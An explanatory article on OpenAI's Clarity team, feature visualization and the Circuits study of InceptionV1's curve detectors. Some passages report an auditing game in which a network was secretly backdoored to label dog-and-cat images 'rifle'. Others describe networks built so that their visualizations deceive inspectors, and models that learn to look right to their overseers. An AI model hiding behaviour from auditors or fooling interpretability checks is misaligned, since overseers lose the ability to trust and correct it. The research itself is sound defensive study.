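# OpenAI's Clarity team and the circuits approach to neural network interpretability

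## Who were the Clarity team, and what were they trying to understand?

The Clarity team was a small research group at the AI company OpenAI that tried to explain an image-recognition network by studying its parts one at a time. Chris Olah led it until December 2020. Its field, interpretability, is the study of what neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. The field exists because engineers don't write a network's rules by hand. They choose the overall design, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs are mostly right. Anyone with a copy of the network can look at those numbers but can learn very little from them alone. The Clarity team thought that, with enough patience, a person could learn to work out what they do.

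### Neurons, weights and directions

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds the products to a constant called the bias. In most image networks, the neuron then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not, a rule called ReLU. The output is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases.

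A simple neuron might take the brightness of three neighbouring pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and apply the weights +1, 0 and −1 with a bias of zero. For the pixels 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, its activation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For three equally bright pixels, it is 0. For 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, the total is −0.8, and the activation is again 0 because negative totals are set to 0. The neuron therefore detects an edge with the bright side on the left.

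A convolution applies the same neuron at every position in the image. Along the row 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, this neuron outputs 0, 0.8 and 0.8, so its activations also show where the edge is.

A second neuron, with the weights −1, 0 and +1, detects edges with the bright side on the right. Together, the two neurons make a layer. An edge with the bright side on the left produces the activations (0.8, 0), and an edge with the bright side on the right produces (0, 0.8). The sum is 0.8 in both cases, so it detects an edge whichever side is bright, which neither neuron does alone. A weighted combination of neurons like this sum is called a direction, because it corresponds to an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron.

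A neuron in the next layer with the weights 1 and 1 would compute that sum. Someone could read the rule "an edge of either kind" from those weights only if they knew what the two inputs stood for. The Clarity team applied this observation to a real network. In his 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described two "not at all easy steps": correctly understanding all the neurons, then understanding the weights connecting them.

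The real network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built at Google and described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet contest (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, 2019). It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. It has around 10,000 neurons, counting each one once even though convolution runs it hundreds of times on a single photograph. A few people could examine all of them in a few years.

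*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article by Olah and colleagues, gives another reason for choosing InceptionV1: its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". Olah and his colleagues did not yet know why. InceptionV1 was a sensible place to start, but because its neurons seemed unusual, it was a poor basis for generalizing about other networks.

### Saliency maps lose trust

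Before 2018, researchers studied weights almost only in the first layer, where the inputs are the red, green and blue values of pixels and need no interpretation. Most work on explaining networks took other approaches. *Feature Visualization* (2017), another article by Olah and colleagues, described two lines of research. One used optimization to make images that show what a part of a network responds to. The other, attribution, tried to identify which parts of a given image were responsible for a given result, usually by producing a saliency map, a heat map over the image that marks the pixels that mattered most.

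The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much a score, such as the one for "dog", would change if each pixel changed slightly. For the toy neuron above, with pixels 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the gradient is just the weights, +1, 0 and −1. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, giving 0.9, 0 and −0.1, which conveniently add up to the activation. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank baseline to the photograph. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backward through the network.

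In November 2017, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that shifting every pixel by the same amount could change the results of several of these methods. Suppose we subtract 1 from every pixel, so that brightness runs from −1 to 0. The toy neuron's activation on the same edge is still 0.8, because the change cancels out. But gradient times input now gives −0.1, 0 and 0.9, which moves the credit from the bright pixel to the dark one.

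Kindermans and colleagues showed the same effect in a network for handwritten digits. They adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift, so the two versions had identical weights and outputs. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both versions. Gradient times input gave different maps, and integrated gradients gave the same maps only with some baselines. By using a checkered pattern as the shift, they could make the checks appear in the explanation of a digit.

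A year later, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested something more basic, whether the map depends at all on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map each time. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from properly trained networks. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed as they randomized the weights. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers, even though the positive and negative values no longer matched the original. An edge detector, which involves no trained network, produced pictures that looked much like some of the saliency maps.

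The plain gradient passed both groups' tests, so the results did not discredit every saliency map. Guided backpropagation passed the first group's test and failed the second's. The results mainly undermined the habit of judging a map by whether it looked sensible, because a map can outline the bird simply by tracing the edges in the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, based on experiments on simple custom tasks, that some of the failures may come from the tasks that Adebayo and colleagues used. They still thought that nobody had a good way to evaluate saliency maps beyond looking at them.

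*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raised a different objection, one that would apply even to a perfectly reliable map. A single pixel means little apart from its neighbours, and a heat map for one class leaves out everything that happens in the layers between input and output. It might show that the ears mattered, but not that the network has a detector for floppy ears or how later layers use it.

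Leavitt and Morcos (2020), at Facebook, criticized both saliency maps and the study of single neurons for relying too heavily on intuition, and said both methods had already misled people. Olah's group needed to answer this criticism as much as other researchers did.

### The group and its division of labour

Olah has no university degree. A fellowship for young people who skip university supported him from 2012, and he then spent about four years at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, where he worked on the DeepDream images of 2015. In a 2021 interview he described two early approaches that had produced little. One used topology to track how a network bends its data, and the other reduced a layer's activations to a few dimensions. He settled on the much simpler approach of finding out what each neuron does and then how the neurons connect.

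The first half of that was well under way by early 2018. Google's blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which accompanied the article of the same name, reported that neurons in the middle of the network detected things such as buttons, patches of cloth and buildings. It also acknowledged that the earlier work had not shown how those neurons connect to what the network does. That year, Olah began trying to explain neurons from their weights.

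Olah continued his research at OpenAI. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the group's work on circuits, includes a statement of each person's contributions. Olah made the first attempts to understand circuits and built several of the tools. Gabriel Goh extended the work, explained several neurons and found the first pattern that recurred across circuits, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialized. Nick Cammarata then studied much larger and deeper circuits, greatly increased the number of neurons the group could explain, and examined curve-detecting neurons in detail. He also brought in ideas from systems biology, which studies networks of interacting molecules. Ludwig Schubert analysed neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Michael Petrov and Shan Carter built software infrastructure with Schubert and Cammarata.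 Olah wrote most of the essay, and Cammarata helped develop its framing.

These jobs overlapped more than that suggests. *Curve Circuits* (2021), a later article in the series, notes that it is hard to separate the authors' contributions to one paper from those to another. Membership was also a little loose. *Zoom In* lists Carter under OpenAI, while Olah's talk the same year names Schubert, Cammarata, Goh and Petrov as the team and lists Carter among friends at other organizations.

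Dario Amodei, who worked with Olah at Google and OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, has called him one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding the inner workings of neural networks. Amodei admits that he is not neutral, because Olah co-founded Anthropic with him and others. Fortune (2026) describes Olah as the company's interpretability research lead.

### A network as an object of natural science

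*Zoom In* answered the charge that the group relied on intuition by describing interpretability as a field that has no agreed methods yet, an idea borrowed from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Some researchers wanted to evaluate interpretability methods with benchmarks, and others with user studies, both of which show whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether a statement about a network was true, and proposed studying the network roughly as a biologist studies an organism.

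This works best on small circuits, where arithmetic is enough to predict the effect of a change. Suppose someone claims that the neuron with weights 1 and 1 detects both kinds of edges because it adds two edge detectors. Then setting the second weight to zero should stop it from detecting edges with the bright side on the right, and one can test this by making the change. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a true statement about a dozen neurons is still far from a statement about what the whole network will do. They also took advice from neuroscientists, who had spent decades learning how claims about single neurons go wrong.

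In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well", with around 80% coverage in the early layers. These figures are the group's assessment of its own understanding. Most of the neurons it had not explained were in the later layers, where features are more abstract.

### The safety motive and the microscope

Olah wanted this understanding largely for safety. He said in 2021 that tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test. A system might also behave well for the wrong reasons, then behave badly when circumstances changed. If people could see how it reached its outputs, they might catch problems nobody had thought to look for.

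*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by another researcher, Evan Hubinger, is the fullest early statement of these views. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah and warned that it was his own interpretation. In a comment on the post, Olah called it "pretty accurate" and added that many of the ideas belonged to colleagues, not all of whom shared his views on safety.

Olah ranked auditing highest among the uses of interpretability. Developers would inspect a model before release and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. The team practised with a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The exercise was well chosen because it had a right answer,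 but when Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later, he was still asking how well the auditors had done.

Olah also hoped that engineers would come to design networks deliberately, as they design bridges, instead of mostly trying things and keeping what scores well. He thought people might train a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already warned that a model trained this way may learn to look right in the interface people use to inspect it.

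The most unusual hope was for a "microscope AI". People would train a network only to predict, then examine it to learn what it had learned, instead of building an agent that acts in the world. Hubinger gives the example of studying Google Translate for the knowledge of language stored inside it, rather than using it to translate. Cammarata coined the term, and Carter and Michael Nielsen, a writer and scientist, shaped the idea. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, and was mostly counting on the other uses.

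Filan was even more doubtful, and gave the example of the board game Go. Programs stronger than any human had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot by watching their moves. But as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs, though he wasn't sure how hard anyone had tried.

All of this depended on whether people could understand a large network at all. Olah imagined something like running a compiler backwards, turning the network into readable code that might be as long as the Linux kernel. In the same discussion, Goh's working standard was that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy. Filan objected that inspecting neurons and weights by hand would not scale, and in 2021 Olah agreed that scale was the main weakness of the approach. The largest circuit the researchers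 had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (weights and biases), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

He was optimistic partly because he guessed that networks become easier to understand as they improve, at least up to roughly human ability, since weak networks rely on muddled concepts. InceptionV1 seemed clearer to him than AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, but Filan pointed out that this was weak evidence of a trend.

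### Timeline, 2015 to 2020

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Google publishes the DeepDream images; Olah is among the authors |
| November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* appears; Kindermans and colleagues publish their test of saliency maps |
| March 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* appears |
| 2018 | Olah begins trying to explain neurons from their weights |
| October 2018 | Adebayo and colleagues publish their randomization tests |
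| March 2019 | *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* maps common combinations of neurons in InceptionV1 |
| 2019 | Olah presents the ideas behind *Zoom In* in a keynote at the VISxAI workshop |
| November 2019 | Hubinger publishes his account of Olah's views on safety |
| March 2020 | *Zoom In* opens the Circuits series |
| December 2020 | Olah leaves OpenAI |

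## How does feature visualization show what a neuron responds to?

To interpret the weights, the group first had to find out what thousands of neurons respond to. Its main tool was feature visualization, which uses optimization to make an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The images can be striking, and other researchers have since tested how much people learn from them.

### Climbing the gradient

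The procedure starts with an image of random noise. Software runs the network on the image, records the chosen neuron's activation, and computes the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels. It then adjusts each pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

With x for the image, a(x) for the activation and η for the step size, a single step, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes it, is

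x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

In practice, researchers also subtract a penalty R(x), called a regularizer, which is large for images that look unnatural. A number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The aim is then to find

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

which means the image x* that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. The procedure usually reaches only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, so different starting noise can lead to a different picture.

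For the edge-detecting neuron with weights +1, 0 and −1, suppose the noise is 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, which gives an activation of 0.1. The gradient is +1, 0, −1. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and raises the activation to 0.3. After five steps, if we keep brightness between 0 and 1, the pixels are 1, 0.6, 0 and the activation is 1, the highest possible. The result correctly shows an edge with the bright side on the left. The middle pixel still has its random starting value because its weight is 0.

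We can now add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. With λ = 1, the best image is 1, 0.5, 0. The middle pixel, which has no effect on the neuron, is now mid-grey instead of leftover noise. With λ = 2, the best images are gentler slopes such as 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, and the activation falls to 0.5. A strong penalty therefore blurs the edge that the neuron detects. Real visualizations are hard to interpret for the same reason, since some of what they show comes from the regularizer.

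### Choosing what to maximize

Convolution applies the same neuron at many positions. The neuron objective maximizes the activation at one position, so the pattern appears once. The channel objective maximizes the sum of the neuron's activations at every position, so the pattern tends to appear all over the image. *Feature Visualization* uses the channel objective for most of its images.

One can visualize an output class by finding an image that maximizes the network's score for it. Olah and his colleagues got better images by maximizing the raw scores than by maximizing the probabilities that the network computes from them. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to make "dog" more probable is often to make the other classes less probable, which doesn't require the image to show a dog.

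The layer objective sums the squared activations in a layer. Because the gradient of a² is 2a, an activation of 0.8 gets eight times the weight of an activation of 0.1 when the image is updated. Optimization therefore amplifies patterns the layer already detects, even faint ones. DeepDream uses this objective, and *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) applied it to ordinary photographs. If a cloud looked a little like a bird, each step made it more birdlike, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky.

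### Removing the noise

Without a regularizer, the method mostly fails. It produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't occur in photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them.

Olah and his colleagues identified part of the cause of the patterns, but did not fully understand where they come from. Some layers move their neurons across the image two pixels at a time. If a neuron is three pixels wide, every second pixel falls under two copies of it, while the pixels in between fall under only one. This makes the gradient alternate between larger and smaller values, and over many steps the unevenness can build into a checkerboard. Pooling layers, which summarize small blocks of activations, have a similar effect.

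One remedy is to shift the image randomly before each step. If a checkerboard with one-pixel squares moves by one pixel, its bright squares land where its dark squares were, so the changes from different steps tend to cancel out. The same shift barely affects an eye or an edge. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps, each with a shift of up to 16 pixels, a change of scale of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees, and a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

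Another remedy is to describe the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the broad waves are much stronger. Olah and his colleagues optimized the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, and rescaled them so that each step changed the broad waves more than the fine ones. They also separated the colour channels, whose values tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

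In principle, this changes how the search reaches the best images but not which images are best. The group could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also led it to different images. Visualizations kept improving as the number of steps grew, which suggests that the search had simply been slow. But the new description also seemed to reduce fine noise when every other regularizer was off.

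A third difficulty is that one image may show only one of the things that activate a neuron. The group therefore optimized several images together and rewarded them for being different. For each image, they computed a table G, whose entry for neurons i and j in a layer is the product of their activations, summed over all positions p:

G(i, j) = Σₚ aᵢ(p) · aⱼ(p)

The table records which neurons are active together, but not where. The diversity term compares the tables for every pair of different images, m and n:

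C = − Σ (Gₘ · Gₙ) / (‖Gₘ‖ ‖Gₙ‖)

Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two tables. It equals 1 when the tables have the same proportions, so images that activate the same combinations of neurons lower the total.

For one neuron, the ordinary method produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had curves running the other way, which suggested that the neuron was really responding to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with that, and they included a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. The diversity term also revealed polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. However, it can mislead, because the pressure to make the images different may add unrelated details.

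### From DeepDream to Microscope

*Feature Visualization* traces the basic idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues showed that it could reveal mistakes in what a network had learned. When they optimized an image for "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms, perhaps because no training image had shown the network a dumbbell without someone holding it. Their images of classes already depended on a regularizer that made neighbouring pixels similar. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* added the diversity term and the rescaled waves, along with an appendix showing every channel in InceptionV1.

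Google's *Building Blocks of Interpretability* used these pictures as labels in 2018. Its interface listed the most active neurons at any position in a photograph and showed a visualization of each one instead of a number. It also estimated how much each neuron contributed to the output by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user could see that the network had detected floppy ears and how much they supported the classification.

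This is the same calculation as gradient times input, which had failed the test of Kindermans and colleagues when applied to pixels. Olah and his co-authors acknowledged that attribution methods were unreliable, but argued that the calculation was well justified between adjacent layers because the relationship there is nearly linear. They were less sure of it between layers further apart, though they expected it to work better from high-level features to the output than from pixels.

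Hundreds of neurons were still too many to look through, so the article also introduced a way to combine neurons that were active together into a few groups. The software computes new groups for each photograph. Google released the research group's visualization library, Lucid, at the same time, with notebooks that let readers reproduce the images in a web browser.

The activations from one photograph show only how neurons combine for that photograph. The activation atlas of 2019 was meant to give an overview. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* presents it as joint work with Google researchers. The team ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. A standard algorithm arranged the million sets of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The team divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations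 in each cell, and made an image for each average. Across the map of one middle layer, the images changed gradually from animal heads to fur, legs, ground, beaches and water.

The team also used the atlas to make testable predictions. One cell suggested that the network used the same combination of neurons for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top classification changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

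They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and about two in five photographs switched to the intended class. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes that patches designed by optimization work far more reliably. But people came up with these patches by looking at the visualizations, so the results show that the visualizations captured something true about the network's behaviour. The atlas is still limited, because it shows only combinations that occur in the chosen photographs, averaging can hide important features, and the layout depends on the algorithm's settings.

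The 2017 appendix covered only InceptionV1, and visualizing neurons with the software was tedious. OpenAI's *Microscope*, a public website, put visualizations of every significant neuron in eight or nine image networks (the announcement gives both numbers) on pages that anyone could link to. This cut the time to check a neuron from minutes to seconds. If someone claimed that a car detector was built from a wheel detector and a window detector, others could look up all three. InfoQ (2020) reported that the site also showed photographs that strongly activated each neuron and plots of its responses to families of synthetic images.

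### Photographs do better

The simplest alternative to feature visualization is to search a dataset for photographs that activate the neuron strongly. *Feature Visualization* argued that photographs can mislead because they don't separate what activates the neuron from what tends to appear alongside it. For example, a dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face, so photographs of dogs may not show which of the two the neuron responds to.

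*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic feature visualizations with photographs in a laboratory at the University of Tübingen. Ten people saw reference images that activated a neuron in InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With no reference images, they did little better than guessing.

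A second experiment, with 23 people, found the same advantage for photographs, and participants who already knew about such networks did no better than the others. Participants did only slightly better on neurons chosen for their clear visualizations than on neurons chosen at random, so selecting favorable examples can't explain much of the synthetic images' success. But Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes.

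The Clarity team could reply that researchers should use both synthetic images and photographs rather than choose between them. *Zoom In* argued that a visualization establishes a causal link, because optimization added everything in the image to make the neuron fire more. The toy neuron shows that this is slightly too strong, since noise and the regularizer also affect the image. Photographs show how the neuron behaves in practice and whether anything else activates it. For curve detectors, visualization was only one of seven kinds of evidence. *Feature Visualization* had also warned that the method "by itself" would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

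If visualizations show causes especially well, they should help people predict how hiding part of an image changes a neuron's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 online workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a plain square. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more.

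Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of reference images, and 60% with no reference images. The visualizations carried some information about causes, but no more than photographs did. One group saw five photographs and four synthetic images together, much as the Clarity team recommended, and did about as well as the others. That result weakens the reply, at least for this task, but it doesn't test the team's full method, which also used the weights.

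*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the last of these studies, bears on Olah's guess that networks become easier to understand as they improve. It repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 neurons in nine networks, which ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

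None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For every network, people were right about 80% of the time with photographs and less often with synthetic images. Scores with synthetic images tended to be lower for more accurate networks. For two of the networks, the researchers also made the task slightly harder by choosing photographs that activated the neuron a little less extremely, and scores with synthetic images dropped almost to chance.

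These results count against Olah's guess, but only for single neurons. A newer network could represent clear features as directions and still score badly. The comparison may also favour InceptionV1, because researchers had refined feature visualization mainly on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network, but they couldn't revisit every choice. A bias towards InceptionV1 in feature visualization wouldn't explain the results with photographs.

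### Networks built to mislead

Human studies measure whether an image helps people, but the image could still misrepresent the neuron. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks with misleading visualizations. They added a neuron to InceptionV1 that could copy either the output neuron for "feather" or another neuron that responds to donuts. A small added classifier distinguished photographs from the noise and synthetic images produced during visualization. For a photograph, it pushed the donut signal below zero, so that ReLU blocked it. For a synthetic image, it blocked the feather signal instead.

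The new neuron therefore responded to feathers in photographs, while its visualization showed a donut. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, so the network behaved almost normally. When the researchers changed the visualizations of the whole output layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*.

They also found a method that needs no classifier. Visualizations usually push activations far higher than photographs do, so the method adds components that stay at zero until an activation exceeds the range photographs produce. In another network, this made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

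This matters for Olah's hope that interpretability could be used for auditing. Developers who wanted to hide something from an outside inspector, and knew the inspector would rely on feature visualization, could prepare the network in advance. Geirhos and colleagues admit that this situation may rarely be realistic, so they also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They compared the activations that each output class's visualization produced in every layer with those from real photographs. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of pizza as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the final third.

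They also proved a theorem about what can be inferred from the images. Two neurons can have the same least and most activating images, and therefore identical perfect visualizations, even if one responds weakly to nearly all other images and the other responds strongly. More generally, if we know only the images that activate a neuron least and most, and its activation on each, no method of predicting its activation on other images is guaranteed to beat guessing the midpoint of those two values, even if we know that a neural network computes the activation.

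The theorem means that an image alone can't prove what a neuron does. But it is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that visualizations usually mislead, and people in the Tübingen laboratory clearly learned something from them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and combining visualizations with other methods, including photographs. The Clarity team had recommended a similar approach in practice, though it put more trust in the causal argument.

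Researchers are still trying to improve the images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) attributes the poor results with people to unrealistic images and to using visualization on its own, and recommends pairing it with methods that look for concepts across several neurons. It also notes a problem with aiming for realism, because an image may have to look unnatural to reveal that a network relies on something it shouldn't.

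Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match a synthetic image to real photographs instead of maximizing the activation. They choose photographs that activate the neuron, record how strong and weak activations are distributed in earlier layers, and adjust the synthetic image until its distribution matches. This discourages images crowded with repeated eyes, because they would contain too many strong activations. They give more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen neuron, to keep out things that merely appear alongside the feature, such as the grass behind a bird's beak.

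Older methods still produced repetitive patterns on recent networks. Görgün and colleagues found in a user study that people understood images from their new method better. They acknowledge that every method they tried, including their own, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. Their images also depend on the photographs they match, so a viewer can no longer assume that a detail is there because it made the neuron fire.

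## What did the Circuits articles claim, and what did they find?

The Clarity team and its collaborators published the Circuits articles between March 2020 and April 2021. They first used feature visualization to form a hypothesis about what a neuron might respond to, then tested it in several other ways and studied the weights connecting the neuron to its neighbours. The articles made three broad claims about neural networks, based mostly on close study of a few groups of neurons in InceptionV1.

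### Three speculative claims

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claimed that:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. Each one corresponds to a direction, which is often just a single neuron, and people can study and understand it rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues called this universality.

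Olah and colleagues described all three claims as speculative, and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, including that the cell is the basic unit of living things. His third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong claim plainly even if it might turn out to be wrong, as Schwann's third did. They also meant their own claims partly as advice about how to study networks.

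Researchers disagreed most about features. Some assumed that many neurons detect meaningful things. Others thought networks rely mainly on texture, or that a neuron that seems to detect an object actually responds to something that often appears with it. Olah and colleagues knew of exceptions, such as a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so they claimed only that the typical neuron or direction is understandable.

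Universality was less essential. People could still study circuits if it were false, but they would have to start again with every network and would probably concentrate on a few important ones. If it were true, they could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for many networks.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) described the main test case, a group of ten neurons in the layer mixed3b, or 3b. Each one responds to curves in a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces. Curves were a modest step beyond edges. They are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input for researchers to trace their connections back to the pixels.

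*Zoom In* listed seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Four come from watching how the neurons respond to images. One of these is feature visualization, which produced curves every time, even with the diversity term. This makes it unlikely that something quite different activates the neurons just as strongly, but it provides little evidence about what causes their weaker responses.

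The researchers also sampled photographs across the whole range of activations for one neuron, 3b:379. Those with the highest activations showed curves in the expected orientation. Lower activations came from curves that were too flat, tilted or otherwise imperfect. Straight lines tended to give totals near zero before ReLU, and curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation gave the most negative totals.

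Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to 3b:379. This avoids most of the problems with saliency maps, because the neuron's total before ReLU is the sum of these products plus the bias. When they turned the products into images, they saw that the curves in the photographs had activated the neuron.

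Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His labels matched the strong activations well, but strong activations are rare. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and he saw no suitable curve in many of those images. The group therefore weighted each case in proportion to its activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

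The remaining 45% is for images Cammarata had labelled as something else, and this is the weakest part of the evidence. The group attributed it to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Cammarata had started seeing afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and the contributions from the previous layer revealed faint curves in some images where he had seen none. This explanation is plausible, but it uses the network's own earlier neurons as the test of whether a curve was there.

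Drawn curves gave the researchers more control. Some raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. The neurons were also fragile, because a barely visible change to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations.

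Finally, they rotated photographs that activated one of the detectors. As that detector's activation fell, the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose, as it should if the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. The ten neurons left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the full circle of orientations, which the group thought were partly filled by neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations.

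In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to investigate these gaps. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, so it can find features that no single neuron represents. When Gorton repeated the tests with drawn curves, some of the learned features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves in the missing orientations.

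Gorton also examined one of the neurons that respond to two orientations. The sparse autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When Gorton trained versions with a stronger penalty for using many features at once, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve ones strengthened. Gorton offers these as examples rather than a systematic test. The examples support the claim that features are directions, but also show that a list of curve-detecting neurons was incomplete even for the group's best-studied case.

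### Reading a grid of weights

The other three kinds of evidence come from the weights. The curve detectors in 3b receive much of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, 3a. These connections use a 5×5 convolution, so each earlier detector connects to each later one through a grid of 25 weights, one for each nearby position.

Olah and colleagues found that when two detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve in that orientation, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. The later neuron detects small pieces of curve arranged along a larger curve. When the two detectors respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

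The following grid is invented but has the same structure. It connects an early detector of arches (curves like ∩) to a later detector of larger arches.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the image contains a shallow arch that passes through the five positions where the weight is 2, and the early detector has an activation of 1 at each of them. The weighted sum is 5 × 2 = 10. Adding the bias of −3 gives the later neuron an activation of 7.

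A straight horizontal line might produce an activation of 0.3 in the early detector at every position in a row. Row 2 gives the highest total, 0.3 × (−1 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 1) = 1.2. Adding the bias gives −1.8, which ReLU sets to zero, so the later neuron does not respond to the line even though the early detector responded weakly.

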